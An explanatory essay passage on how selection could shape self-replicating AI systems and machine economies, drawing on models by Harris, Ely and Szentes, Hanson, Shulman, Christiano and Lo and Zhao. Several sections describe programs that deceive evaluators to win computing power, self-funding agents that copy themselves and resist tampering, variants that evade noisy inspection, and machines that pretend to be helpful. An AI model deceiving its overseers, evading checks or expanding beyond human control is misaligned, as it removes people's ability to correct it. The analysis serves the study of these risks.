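Suppose the upper limit on fitness is 2 and η is 5%. Every unlocked program loses at least 5% of its offspring to locked lines, so the unlocked part of the population can grow by a factor of at most 1.9 per generation. A locked line with a fitness of 1.95 will outgrow it, and one with a fitness of 1.99 will outgrow both. Average fitness therefore approaches 2. If fitness had no upper limit, however, a large share of the population could keep having very low fitness even with locking. A company could do something similar to locking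 by always running some unchanged copies of each system alongside the redesigned ones.

### Why evaluators may breed deceivers

People never lose control of the computing power in Harris's model, so the population is domesticated. It can still become deceptive. Harris supposes that a program's fitness has two parts, which add together:

f = f_C + f_D

The first term is the fitness a program gains through real capability, and the second is the fitness it gains by deceiving its evaluators. He also assumes that the two evolve independently. If both of his conditions hold, average fitness approaches its maximum, which programs can reach only by being as capable and as deceptive as possible.

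Suppose capability can contribute up to 1.5 to a program's growth factor per generation, and deception up to 0.3. The best honest programs then multiply by 1.5 per generation, and equally capable deceivers by 1.8. If 1% of these programs start as deceivers and all of them copy themselves exactly, deceivers will make up half the population after about 25 generations, even if no evaluator wants deceptive programs.

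The result depends on deception being an advantage. If evaluators catch a deceiver and give its descendants no computing power, its line ends. With the numbers above, honesty becomes the better strategy if evaluators catch more than one deceiver in six per generation, because five-sixths of 1.8 is 1.5. When Boudry says that companies retrain models that deceive people, he is in effect claiming that evaluators catch enough deceivers. The comparison with antibiotics suggests that they might not keep doing so, because the deceivers they miss will have the most descendants.

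Harris suggests allocating computing power by how well programs perform on well-defined tasks instead of by human judgement. Programs might still find ways to score well without doing what people wanted, but selection would no longer specifically favour fooling people. It might just favour fooling automatic scorers instead, which is what the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to do.

The model leaves out a lot that could matter. Its programs don't communicate, form coalitions, reuse one another's code or adjust to what people do. It also assumes that each program descends from a single parent, but companies already train models on other models' outputs. So the model shows how selection by people could favour deception, but we can't use it to predict how quickly this would happen in practice.

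### Agents that pay their own way

Harris's assumption that people allocate the computing power would fail if AI agents could buy their own. People have been trying for several years to build software that can do this. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes a program that ran on a test version of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network in 2022. Its makers want to create artificial agents that live for themselves rather than as tools for people.

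Language models let such agents do more. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) explains that an agent can now hold cryptocurrency and use it to pay for running the language model that makes its decisions. Some services sell access to a model without requiring an account, and secure hardware can prevent anyone from tampering with the agent to stop it.

Marvin Tong of the computing network Phala developed Spore.fun, which combines these tools with reproduction. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), people can hold an agent's digital tokens, and when the tokens' total value reaches 500,000 (presumably dollars), the agent can have two "children". The token holders vote on the children's characteristics and purpose, and agents that perform badly die out. Botao Amber Hu and Helena Rong studied the project in *Spore in the Wild* (2025). *Conversable Complexity* (2026), which discusses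 their work, describes the agents as exposed to markets, online attention, and contact with people and other agents.

Spore.fun seems to have all five of Rana and Singh's properties, but people's money helps determine which agents reproduce, and people's votes shape each new generation. This makes it closer to breeding than to blind selection. People who hold tokens in the hope that the price will rise have a reason to vote for children that attract more money and attention. An agent is useful to these breeders if it grows, so people could select for growth without losing control of reproduction.

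*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) examines whether agents could operate without any such votes. A person starts one agent, which can rent more servers and set up copies of itself. The copies inherit its economic settings and form a network with it for delivering files. The researchers ran the software on replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server rental market, so it hasn't yet been tested with real customers and suppliers.

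All these agents rely on people for nearly everything physical. People build and run the servers and supply the electricity. Companies train the language models, and an agent that can pay to run a model is still far from being able to train one. People also provide most of the money. If they lost interest in Spore.fun's tokens, its agents could buy computing power only if other agents paid them, and those agents would need an income too.

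## What would prices measure in an economy of machines without human buyers?

If AI agents bought computing power only from one another, and no person ever paid them for anything, many people would call this a physical process rather than an economy. We usually explain prices by what buyers want and can afford, but these agents would buy things only to make more of the same things. An article on the website Resilience argues that capital can't accumulate in the aggregate without labour or consumers, because people with no income don't buy cars or pay their mortgages. It adds that if machines made machines at no cost, there would be no money involved and "basically no value created at all".

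*AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the labour theory of value. It assumes that only living labour creates new value and that machines only pass on the value they contain. Profit comes from the part of this new value that workers don't receive as wages. So if machines replace nearly all workers and no new kinds of work appear, the rate of profit tends to zero.

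This follows from the assumption, but an economy can also have a surplus unrelated to labour. If a site starts the year with 100 robots and ends it with 137, having bought nothing from outside, it has 37 more robots than it needs to carry on as before. A model from the 1930s shows how to price them.

### Prices without consumers

*A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (von Neumann, 1945) describes an economy in which processes turn goods into other goods. The economy includes human workers, but their food is treated as another input, like coal for a furnace. All income beyond such necessities goes back into production. If we replace the workers with robots and their food with electricity, the equations stay the same. Peskin (2019) points out in *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium* that the model does not distinguish between producers and consumers.

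Suppose process i uses up aᵢⱼ of good j and yields bᵢⱼ of it one period later. It runs at intensity xᵢ, and good j has the price pⱼ. Von Neumann looked for a state in which the whole economy grows by the same factor α each period, with an interest factor β:

α Σᵢ aᵢⱼxᵢ ≤ Σᵢ bᵢⱼxᵢ for every good j

β Σⱼ aᵢⱼpⱼ ≥ Σⱼ bᵢⱼpⱼ for every process i

The first line means that the economy can't use more of a good than it has just made. If it makes more than it uses, the price of that good is zero. The second line means that no process earns more than the rate of interest. If one did, prices or interest would rise until the extra profit disappeared. A process that earns less doesn't run. Von Neumann proved that these conditions always have a solution and that the growth rate equals the interest rate in every solution.

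Suppose an economy has only robots and energy. In farming, a robot uses one unit of energy to tend solar panels, and the period ends with the same robot and three units. In building, a robot uses two units to make a second robot. If 169 robots farm and 100 build, they start with 269 robots and 369 units of energy and end with 369 robots and 507 units. Both stocks grow by about 37%, so the same split works again in the next period.

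To find this split, let k robots farm for each one that builds. The number of robots then grows by a factor of (k + 2)/(k + 1) and energy by a factor of 3k/(k + 2). The two factors are equal when k is about 1.69. For larger economies, QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* explains how a computer can find the growth factor by trying values and narrowing the range.

We can find the price of a robot the same way, by looking for the price at which both processes earn the same return.

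| Price of a robot, in units of energy | Return on farming | Return on building |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 20% |
| 4.37 | 37% | 37% |
| 6 | 29% | 50% |

If robots cost less than 4.37 units, moving them from building to farming would be profitable, and robots would become scarce. If they cost more, energy would become scarce.

Balinski and Young (1974), in *Interpreting von Neumann model prices as marginal values*, showed that, apart from mathematical technicalities, a good's price is the rate at which growth falls as consumption of that good increases. The price of 4.37 therefore means that regularly taking robots out of this economy would slow its growth 4.37 times as much as taking out the same number of units of energy. This is true even if nobody buys anything. A single program that controlled every robot could calculate these prices and use them for planning without paying them.

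The objection still has some force, because the model assumes that all income goes back into production and doesn't explain why anyone would want this. Selection could be part of the explanation. In Peskin's version, each process spends everything it earns on inputs, so its size is multiplied each period by its revenue divided by its costs, and this ratio is its fitness. Peskin suggests simulating economies with many random processes and expects the productive ones to gradually displace the others.

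### Things that only people enjoy

Suppose the solar panels also shade a lawn where people like to sit. No process uses the shade, so there is always a surplus of it, and its price is zero. Peskin's version shows why a surplus must be free. Since every process spends all its earnings, total spending on a market day equals the total value of the goods for sale. If no good were in short supply and some goods with a positive price went unsold, spending would be less than that total, which is impossible.

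The shade would remain, because it costs nothing to produce, but concerts would disappear. Suppose a robot can give a concert while farming, but brings in only two units of energy that period instead of three. If the concert's price is zero, the robot's owner earns 19%, compared with 37% from farming alone, so the robot stops giving concerts. This happens even if people love them, because their enjoyment doesn't produce any robots or energy.

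This changes if people own the robots and spend some of the profits. According to HET Website's *Von Neumann System*, the rate of interest then equals the growth rate divided by the share of profits that owners save. If owners spend a quarter of their profits on concerts, robots still earn 37%, but growth falls to about 28%. The price of a concert is now one unit of energy, which is what the robot gives up to perform. A little over half of the robots now both farm and perform. The owners' tastes therefore determine the number of concerts, but the price of a concert still depends on what it takes to produce one.

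The holdings of owners who spent nothing would still grow at 37%. If these owners started with 1% of the robots and prices stayed the same, they would have 99% after about 130 periods. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas suggests sovereign wealth funds like Alaska's as a way to give people a stake in capital and keep up demand.

Until machines earn enough to pay for their own expansion, human income also matters as a source of funding. Workers' savings help fund automation, as *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) points out, so replacing workers can reduce the money available to replace more of them. Machines may therefore be technically able to reproduce before they can afford to.

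### Do machines consume?

Von Neumann's model treats a robot's electricity as an input, but we could also say that the robot consumes it. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, a two-part Darden School of Business article about the economist Anton Korinek's work, describes his proposal to treat humans and machines as two kinds of goal-oriented entity that absorb scarce resources and contribute labour. People eat food and machines absorb electricity, he says, "but the basic economic function is the same".

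A set of slides by Korinek (2018), *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, contrasts this with ordinary economics, where people consume and machines receive investment. In his framework, both absorb spending to maintain themselves, improve or multiply, which is close to Ellen's three factors. Total output depends on human labour, machine labour and something that nobody can make more of, such as land. People and machines divide this output between them:

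Xₕ + Xₘ = F(AₕLₕ, AₘLₘ, T)

Xₕ and Xₘ are what humans and machines absorb, L is the labour of each, A is the productivity of that labour and T is the fixed resource. More machines can support more people if the machines are productive enough, but otherwise their upkeep leaves less for people. The framework also allows an economy with no people, which Korinek describes as "of the machines by the machines for the machines". He adds that machines don't need consciousness to absorb resources. But "for the machines" suggests that they benefit, and absorbing resources isn't enough to show that they do.

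The Darden School of Business cites the $20 billion that technology companies spent on server farms in 2018 as evidence that machines already absorb a growing share. That spending doesn't favour Korinek's view over the ordinary one, because people owned those companies and used their services, so it could have been investment on behalf of human customers.

Korinek's framework is more useful for measuring growth. He suggests that the goods machines use become cheaper relative to the goods people consume. Suppose total spending rises by 5% in a year, while the price of machine goods falls by 10% and the price of human goods rises by 3%. The economy has then grown by about 17% measured in machine goods, but by about 2% measured in human goods.

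People have long argued about whether machines consume. In one online debate about automation, a participant said that trucks and fridges are best modelled as consumers because they use up valuable resources and leave waste. A second participant wondered whether a squirrel eating an acorn would then be part of the economy. He noted that we count what our cells use, even cancer cells, as our own consumption, and thought we should likewise count what a machine uses as its owner's consumption.

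The economy's net income depends partly on bookkeeping, even when the robots do the same things. In the two-good economy, they start the period with goods worth about 1,545 units of energy and end it with goods worth about 2,120. If the electricity they used, 369 units, counts as an input, net income is 575 units, all of it investment. If it counts as consumption, net income is 944 units, 39% of it consumption.

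A robot's use of electricity leaves less for everyone else, even if the accounts list that electricity as an intermediate good. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) warns that even in a rapidly growing economy, competing uses could push the price of food beyond what most people can pay. It gives the example of biofuels, which played a role in recent famines.

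### Can prices contain self-serving machines?

In the models so far, a robot does the task its owner assigns it. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) considers machines whose software decides how to divide their output between copies of themselves and goods for people. People still own the firms and the electricity, and they want consumption goods. Each firm runs one machine, which must be replaced every period. A machine of type h first makes h copies of itself, including its software, and turns the rest of its output into goods for people.

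The best type for people is h = 1. Suppose a fixed supply of electricity lets 100 machines make three units of output each. Each machine uses one unit to replace itself, which leaves 200 units of goods for people. If 400 machines shared the same electricity, each might make only one unit and need it to replace itself. People would then get nothing, even though total output would have risen from 300 units to 400.

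If buyers can read the software, prices can stop the variant from outgrowing the ordinary machines. Suppose any machine with h above 1 sells for nothing. A firm that has one can't make money from its copies, so it won't pay for enough electricity to make more than one copy. But readable software doesn't guarantee such prices. If every type of machine sold for the same price as a unit of consumption goods, firms wouldn't care whether their machines made copies or consumption goods, and the variant would spread even though everyone could read its code.

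If buyers can't tell the types apart, all machines have the same price and receive the same amount of electricity. The variants that copy themselves more will then spread, and the only stable outcome is for machines to make nothing but machines. Bringing back a few machines with h = 1 wouldn't help, because by then each machine gets only enough electricity to make one unit, and it makes its own replacement first.

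Ely and Szentes' main result is that the same thing happens when buyers can see almost everything. They now observe how many copies a machine's parent made, plus a random error of at most a. They accept any reading between 1 − a and 1 + a as normal, since ordinary machines produce such readings too. Even if they destroy every machine with a higher reading, a variant multiplies each generation by

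h × G(1 + a − h)

where G(x) is the probability that the error is no greater than x. Ely and Szentes assume that large errors become smoothly rarer towards the limit. A very small increase in h then brings a proportional gain in copies and a much smaller risk of detection.

Suppose the error is at most 0.1 and its probability falls steadily with distance from zero. Buyers then have a 12.5% chance of catching a variant that makes 1.05 copies, so that variant dies out. They have only a 0.5% chance of catching one that makes 1.01 copies, so it grows by about 0.5% per generation. With better measurement, the successful variants make fewer extra copies, but they never disappear.

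The smoothness assumption matters a lot, because if all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch the 1.01 variant 5% of the time and that variant would shrink.

The result also doesn't show how quickly the variant would spread. In the smooth example, the variant would take about 1,900 generations to grow from 1% of the population to 99%. With errors of at most 0.01, even the best-placed variant would take about 184,000 generations. Buyers in the model look only at the latest reading. If they kept records of whole lineages, the errors would average out, and a steady excess of 1% would be obvious after about 400 generations, when the variant would have multiplied only about sevenfold.

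In the outcome where machines make only machines, people supply all their electricity and receive nothing for it. The model includes no government or other way for people to act together, but real people in that position would presumably switch the machines off. The prices of machines and electricity are both zero, because Ely and Szentes measure them in consumption goods and there are none. The electricity would still have value by von Neumann's standard, since the machines could use more of it to make more machines.

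### Does money only stand for energy and matter?

Ellen's view that money ultimately reflects only the matter and energy available for processing doesn't fit the two-good economy, where a robot takes two units of energy to build but costs 4.37. Ellen also thinks money would lose its value if energy ran out, and he is right that money can't buy what doesn't exist.

The rest of the price is a charge for waiting. The builder needs the two units at the start of the period, and with 37% interest they cost 2.74 by the end. Building also occupies a robot for a period, which costs 37% of 4.37, or another 1.63. The robot and the energy can't contribute to growth elsewhere while they are used for building.

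Prices also depend on know-how. If somebody discovered how to build a robot with one unit of energy instead of two, the robot's price would fall to 3 units and growth would rise to 50%, even though the site would have the same robots and energy as the day before. Similarly, *We Won't be Missed* predicts that once computers can do all economically valuable work, wages will converge to the cost of the computing power needed to replace a worker. That cost would depend on the design of chips and programs as well as the price of electricity.

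Ellen's claim works better for the economy as a whole. *Implications of zero-growth economics analysed with an agent-based model* (2025) cites research that found no real-world evidence of economic growth decoupling from the use of energy and materials. If this is right, a machine economy that kept growing would need more of both. But two goods that took the same energy to make could still have different prices.

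Natural resources are limited, although von Neumann assumed they could expand without limit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that a self-growing industrial base will keep accelerating until natural resources become scarce. Land suitable for solar panels would then have a price of its own, since machines couldn't make more of it. If growth stopped and interest fell to zero, the charge for waiting would disappear, and a robot would be worth the two units of energy used to build it. So Ellen's claim is closest to true for a machine economy that has stopped growing.

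## Could care for humans, or any value besides growth, survive the competition?

Ellen rejects two ways that people who were no longer customers might still have a place among self-sufficient machines. The first is that some machines might look after them, and the second is that people might have something to sell that machines wanted.

Ellen thinks care grows out of shared needs. People look after themselves and their close relatives first, and then their tribe, because tribes whose members looked after one another beat the tribes around them. A few people come to care about all of humanity after a lifetime of spiritual practice, but Ellen can think of nobody in history who came close to caring for all organic life. Where two parties have no needs in common, he thinks they can only trade with or exploit each other. Kindness among machines wouldn't help us either, because the more thoroughly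 they met one another's needs, the less of the planet we could live on. As with restraint, he thinks a small group of machines that didn't care would be enough to undo the kindness of the rest.

Landry makes the stronger claim that two agents' goals converge over time to the extent that the agents share a metabolism, meaning a way of taking in and using energy and materials. He argues that their goals drift apart to the extent that their metabolisms differ.

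Ecology gives us some reason to doubt this. Animals with the same needs often compete most fiercely with each other, because they want the same food and nesting holes. People share nearly all their biochemistry with wolves, yet exterminated them across much of Europe. Volunteers also spend their weekends restoring steam locomotives, though they don't share the locomotives' need for coal and boiler water. So shared needs don't guarantee care and aren't necessary for it. Ellen could reply that restoring locomotives is a hobby that harms people's survival and reproduction too little for selection to remove it. If so, whether machines could care about us matters less than how much caring would put them at a disadvantage.

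One of Ellen's correspondents was more hopeful, expecting the leading AIs to be curious and creative, and therefore to value variety, including the experiences of living bodies. A society of AIs would also have reason to restrain competition, since ruthless competition would probably doom the AIs along with us.

The correspondent admitted that an AI could want people around without wanting each of them to be safe, just as a collector who loves butterflies may still pin them. The point about restraint has a similar weakness, because machines could make peace with one another and leave people out of the agreement. In 1884, European governments met in Berlin to avoid conflict with one another over their rival claims in Africa, and they didn't invite the Africans.

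### What is an hour of human work worth?

Ellen's argument about labour leaves out the fact that a slower worker can free a faster one for other tasks. Suppose a robot can fit 12 pumps or sort 60 kilograms of scrap metal in an hour, while a person can fit one pump or sort 20 kilograms. If the person sorts scrap for an hour, they save a robot 20 minutes, in which it can fit four pumps. So the machines gain from hiring the person at any hourly wage worth less than the fitting of four pumps. The person has what economists call a comparative advantage in sorting, because that is the job at which they are least far behind.

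This shows that the work is worth something, but not that it is worth enough to live on. Someone who sorts scrap for eight hours a day saves the machines 2 hours and 40 minutes of robot time. If the farmland that feeds this person could instead hold solar panels that run ten robots day and night, it would give the machines 240 robot-hours a day, 90 times what the person's work saves. Similarly, horses could still pull carts after cars became cheap, but for most owners the work no longer covered the cost of feed and stabling.

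The wage would also fall as robots became cheaper, since no machine would pay a person more for an hour of sorting than it would cost to have a robot do the same work in 20 minutes. People who owned the farmland could live on what they grew, or on rent, whatever happened to wages. But the theory of comparative advantage assumes that both sides keep what they own and can refuse a bad offer, so it gives no reason to expect machines to pay rent for land they could take.

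### Growing first and caring later

If people have nothing to sell, machines that care for them give up time or resources and get nothing to trade in return. In the earlier example, variant B worked for people two hours a day and fell further behind variant A every year. Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano, who both write about the long-term future, have argued that agents with values besides growth could avoid falling behind by waiting to act on those values.

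Shulman imagines two civilisations that start to settle an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people who lead rich, happy lives, and the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. Both send out probes that land near a star, build more probes and launch them. The Eudaimonians can wait to produce any happiness until they have reached the most distant galaxies they can, and in the meantime they can do almost exactly what the Locusts do. Their one handicap is that every probe must carry an instruction about what to do at the end. Shulman suggests this might slow them by one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, and chance events such as meteorite impacts would matter far more than that gap.

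Christiano argues that competition in general does little to select among the final goals of agents that care about the distant future. Because of instrumental convergence, these agents all have reason to gather resources now, whatever their final goals. Selection does favour patience, much as investors who spend slowly end up richer than those who spend quickly.

Christiano gives two reasons why we haven't seen this among animals. Animals rarely work backwards from a distant goal, so selection had to favour urges that led more directly to survival and offspring. People plan further ahead but can't choose their children's values, so each generation starts with a fresh set. Machines might have neither limitation.

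Suppose a third variant, C, wants to help people as much as B does but waits a century to start. Until then it grows by 10% a year, like A, instead of B's 8%, so selection doesn't favor A over C. If B and C start with equal numbers, C has about 6.3 times as many machines as B after 100 years and can use them to do far more for people.

But there have to be people left to help. An agent that wants the universe to contain happy people can wait a century or a billion years to act, but one that cares about people alive now can't, because they need farmland and clean water in the meantime. Christiano expects concerns about the near future to lose influence as patient agents come to dominate. His argument therefore gives more reason to hope that human values will survive than that humans will.

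How much machines would give up by keeping people alive in the meantime depends on where the machines are. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so machines that had spread through the solar system could leave the whole planet alone and lose almost nothing. If they hadn't yet left the Earth, they would be giving up nearly everything they could use. On this reasoning, competition would put people in most danger early on.

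Waiting also requires the machines' goals to survive a very large number of copyings, and the machines need the foresight to see that growth serves those goals and the self-control to stop growing when it no longer does. The extra goal must take few resources to hold, which is true of an instruction in storage but not of two hours' work a day. A reader of Shulman's essay added that the Eudaimonians must be able to defend what they have with few resources. Otherwise they would have to keep putting everything into weapons for as long as there were Locusts nearby, and would never make anyone happy.

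### Racing for empty stars

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) describes a race to colonize space in which leaders who hold anything back fall behind. Colonists send seeds to stars, where they grow into colonies that launch more seeds. Whoever arrives first gets the star, because nobody can enforce a claim to an empty one. The colonists differ in their values and act independently, and the race has lasted long enough for the fastest to lead it.

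The number of new colonies that each colony founds, G, is

G = R/(C × A)

R is the resources the colony has for seeds at launch, C is the amount of those resources each seed takes, and A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the journey. Suppose colonies wait 50 years and launch 1,000 seeds, and one seed in 100 survives. Each colony then founds ten more. A colony that launched only 100 seeds after 20 years would still replace itself, and its line would gain 30 years in every generation. After ten generations it would be 300 years ahead and would take the empty stars first.

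If colonies could move at a given speed and still multiply, some could give up part of that growth to move slightly faster. Hanson concludes that at the leading edge G must equal 1, meaning that on average one of the seeds a colony launches survives. A colony that spent some of its resources on looking after others would have to slow down to replace itself, and would lose its place at the front.

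*The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) predicts that frontier colonists will devote little to luxuries and ignore what happens to a star's resources once their seeds have left. Hanson thinks they could still find happiness and nobility in such a life. He claims only that his assumptions have at least a 5% chance of fitting at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now.

The Eudaimonians could compete in this race because they would spend nothing on happiness until it was over. In a reply to Shulman, Hanson agreed that patient competitors could end up with a large share of the remaining resources, but said this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. The outcome then depends largely on how many generations the race lasts. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops, which gives selection many generations to act, whereas a model of long-range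 settlement has only a few. Shulman adds that the expansion of the universe puts all but the nearer galaxies out of reach. Without this limit, even a handicap of one part in a trillion would eventually be decisive.

Most of the settled region would also be far behind the frontier. Hanson expects colonists who have fallen slightly behind to gamble on catching up, because lines that gave up too easily would have few descendants near the front. But once a colony has no realistic chance of catching up, it can use its remaining resources however it likes without affecting the race. Locusts would presumably keep launching seeds, while Eudaimonians could start pursuing what they had wanted all along.

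On Earth, the machines might not have to race. Hanson's result assumes that the first to arrive gets everything, but a machine site with a secure claim to an ore deposit could leave it in the ground for a century, and spare the people living above it, without losing the deposit to a faster rival.

In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson says that people who are content to pursue the values they have now, and don't try to win the evolutionary game, must accept that tendencies like theirs will become a declining fraction of future behaviour. But a group can keep growing while its share falls. If A and B start out equally common, B's share falls to 14% in a century, yet its numbers grow about 2,200-fold. The people B looks after are in danger once metal or land runs short and A can grow only by taking what B has.

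### Machines that need rescuing

Competition could also favour helping people now, if helpful machines got something in return. Lo and Zhao show how this could happen even if people give nothing back in ordinary times. Copies of one AI model share the same trained parameters and often the same infrastructure, so a single fault can stop them all at once. If people then restore only the copies that have helped them, helping people insures a copy against such a failure.

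In the model, each generation of AI is one cycle of training and deployment. With probability p, a shock hits every copy in a lineage. In an ordinary cycle, a copy that works only for its own spread produces m new copies, and one that helps people produces m(1 − c), where c is the cost of helping. After a shock, people restore each helpful copy with probability s and each selfish one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they choose. A copy that people restore has H successors, and every copy has K more through the lineage's own repairs. If a share f of the copies help people, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

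I(f) = p log[(1 − s)H + K + f(2s − 1)H] + (1 − p) log[m(1 − fc)]

The first term covers shocks, when more helpers lead people to restore more copies, and the second covers ordinary cycles, when more helpers slow growth. The formula uses logarithms because growth compounds, so one cycle with no successors wipes out the gains from any number of good cycles.

Suppose shocks come in 2% of cycles, helping carries a 10% penalty, an ordinary selfish copy produces 1.5 new copies, and a restored copy has one successor. Suppose also that people choose perfectly which copies to restore, and that the machines can't restore themselves.

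| Share of copies that help people | Long-run growth per cycle |
|---|---|
| 0% | None (dies out at the first shock) |
| 10% | 40.7% |
| 20% | 41.3% |
| 50% | 39.5% |
| 100% | 34.2% |

A lineage without helpers outgrows all the others until the first shock, which comes after 50 cycles on average, and then it is gone. A lineage in which every copy helps is safe but slow. Selection favours something in between, which Lo and Zhao calculate as

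f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(K/H)/(2s − 1)

If the result is negative, the favoured share is zero, and if it is above 1, every copy helps. The first term is the value of help as insurance. The second subtracts for selfish copies that people restore by mistake, and the third subtracts for the machines' own repairs, which make human help less valuable. With the same figures for shocks and costs, the favoured share changes as follows:

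| How often people choose correctly | Machines' own restoration, compared with people's | Favoured share of helpers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 20% |
| 95% | None | 15% |
| 90% | None | 8% |
| 85% | None | 0% |
| 100% | One tenth | 10% |
| 95% | One tenth | 4% |
| 100% | One quarter | 0% |

So there are two thresholds. If the machines can't restore themselves, selection favours some help only when

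s > [(1 − p)c + p]/[(1 − p)c + 2p]

which here means that people must choose correctly more than 85.5% of the time. If people choose perfectly, selection favours some help only when

K/H < p/[(1 − p)c]

or about 0.2 in this case. Machines could therefore stop benefiting from helpfulness when they were still only a fifth as good as people at restoring themselves. And if people choose at random, selection favours no help at all, even if help makes people richer and better able to support AI. Every lineage shares that benefit, including those that did nothing to produce it.

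People could get much more help by also rewarding it in ordinary cycles. Suppose they give the copies they judge helpful an extra B times the normal output. Selection then favours lineages in which every copy helps, as long as (2s − 1)B is at least c, where s is the accuracy of people's judgments and c is the share of normal output a copy loses by helping. If s is 95% and c is 10%, a reward of just over 11% would be enough.

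Having a few helpers protects a lineage only if copies of a model behave differently from one another. Lo and Zhao assume that each copy chooses independently. If all the copies did the same thing in any given cycle, then with 95% accuracy and the figures above, selection would favour no help instead of 15%. This is a serious limitation, because copies of one model often behave alike.

The model also defines help by its effect on people, so a lineage could have the favoured share of helpers even if none of its copies cared about anyone.

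### Why the favoured amount may be too little

Selection favours the share of helpful copies that is best for the lineage, but people may need a larger share. Lo and Zhao assume that human numbers would grow at a steady rate without AI. In their model, helpful copies add to this growth, selfish ones reduce it, and both effects strengthen as the ratio of AI to people rises.

Suppose a helpful copy does twice as much good as a selfish one does harm. Once AI is so common that its effects outweigh everything else, at least a third of the copies must help, or the human population will fall. But if people choose perfectly and machines are a tenth as good at restoring themselves, selection favours only 10% of copies helping. Out of every ten copies, one then does two units of good and the other nine do nine units of harm in total. If the machines can also grow faster than people without being rescued,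 the human population eventually shrinks towards zero, even though selection still favours some help.

A falling human population can make this worse. If fewer people can restore fewer machines, helping people becomes less valuable as insurance and selection favours less of it, so human numbers fall further. The same feedback can work in people's favour if their numbers grow quickly enough at the start. In one set of 1,000 simulations that differed only in when shocks occurred, help reached the level people needed within ten human generations in 52% of cases. Early shocks benefited people by holding back the AI population while human numbers were growing.

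In the model, however, machines that can't restore themselves at all can't drive human numbers to zero, even if they help people too little to keep the human population growing. As human numbers fall, people can rescue fewer machines, so each shock destroys more of the AI population. The harm to people then lessens, and their numbers can recover.

But this dependence might not last. At 95% accuracy, a lineage that gives up one unit of output to help people gains nine units of restoration after a shock. If a unit spent on its own backup systems restored more than nine, selection would favour lineages that stopped helping people and spent everything on backups instead.

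Dependence could also disappear without any new technology. Suppose people can restore a million machines after a shock, and the machines can restore 5% of their own copies. While there are a million machines, people can restore 20 times as many as the machines can. By the time there are 4.1 million, people can restore too small a share of them for selection to favour helping people at all, even if people choose perfectly which machines to restore.

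People may also stop choosing carefully among machines. It takes work to find out which machines have been helpful, and people who don't do that work can still benefit from it. Lo and Zhao show that if everyone benefits equally, the people who check lose out to those who don't, until nobody checks. Their model leaves out taxes and public agencies, which real people can use to share the work. They say that the quantities in the model are difficult to estimate, and that their thresholds are theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

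### A single authority

Hanson describes the most thorough way to hold off selection. A strong central government would give all colonists nearly the same personality, and each would work to stop their neighbours, descendants and future selves from changing. If the standard personality wanted to spread slowly, or to look after people, growth-oriented variants would never get started.

One drawback is a loss of variety, since such a government would have to suppress harmless differences along with dangerous ones. If it started with the wrong values, nobody would be able to correct them. It would also be made of machinery whose components could come under selection, so it would have to keep control of them despite that selection. Whether control can do this is the question at issue in step 5 of substrate-needs convergence.

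Hanson thinks a central authority's power would run out with distance. While the centre is still growing and inventing quickly, it can overrun a rebel colony later with a richer and more advanced force. Once growth and invention slow, rebels who leave at close to the speed of light can stay ahead of any punishment. Distance is no obstacle on Earth, where light can reach the far side of the planet in less than a tenth of a second. An authority would therefore have to establish control before independent colonists got too far away.

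For now, people have some of this authority over AI, because they decide which systems to deploy. Lo and Zhao find that the effects of those decisions may not outlast people's control. Suppose helpful AIs leave 5% fewer copies per AI generation than selfish ones, there are 50 AI generations to each human one, shocks are rare, and people restore helpful and selfish copies alike. In a single human generation, the ratio of fully helpful lineages to selfish ones would fall to about 8% of its starting value. The decline is slower if people keep favouring helpful copies. In three simulations where they did, the population typically took between 12 and 45 human generations to come close to its long-run level of helpfulness. People might therefore see much more helpfulness for centuries than selection would ultimately sustain.

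### Exact copying

Machines could instead protect their values by using error correction to copy them exactly. This takes very little storage. The larger drawback is that exact copying also preserves mistakes, including a badly worded goal. Shulman suggests that, instead of a fixed goal, probes could carry an instruction to obey later orders, but then whoever sent those orders could change what the probes valued.

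Exact copying also doesn't affect selection between variants that already differ, so B would still lose ground to A. Exact copying would be enough only if every machine started with the same values and nobody ever built a different kind. Ensuring that would probably take a central authority.

### Mutual policing

Machines that want to restrain competition could also watch one another. This needs no central government, and the enforcers are already close to any offender. In a March 1998 email discussion of Hanson's model, Wei Dai suggested that colonists in the same area could enforce the rules. Hanson replied that the resources needed to catch colonists who slipped ahead would rise roughly exponentially with their lead. If each extra light-year doubled the resources needed, catching an offender ten light-years ahead would take about a thousand times as much as catching one who had only just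 broken away. On Earth there is less room to run, but delay still makes enforcement harder, because there are more machines to remove as the variant spreads.

Policing takes resources that a machine could have used for growth, so machines that leave it to others grow faster. People likewise gain by leaving others to check which AIs have been helpful. To prevent this among machines, those that do the policing would have to punish machines that don't take part as well as those that break the rules.

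Very harsh punishment can also favor machines that only pretend to be helpful. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, inspectors misjudge a machine 10% of the time. Being helpful reduces a machine's growth by 10%, pretending to be helpful reduces it by 15%, and escaping inspection reduces it by 20%. Helpful machines grow fastest only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of an offender's successors. Openly selfish machines grow fastest below that range, and pretenders grow fastest above it. Pretenders benefit from the larger penalty because inspectors never catch them but sometimes punish helpful machines by mistake.

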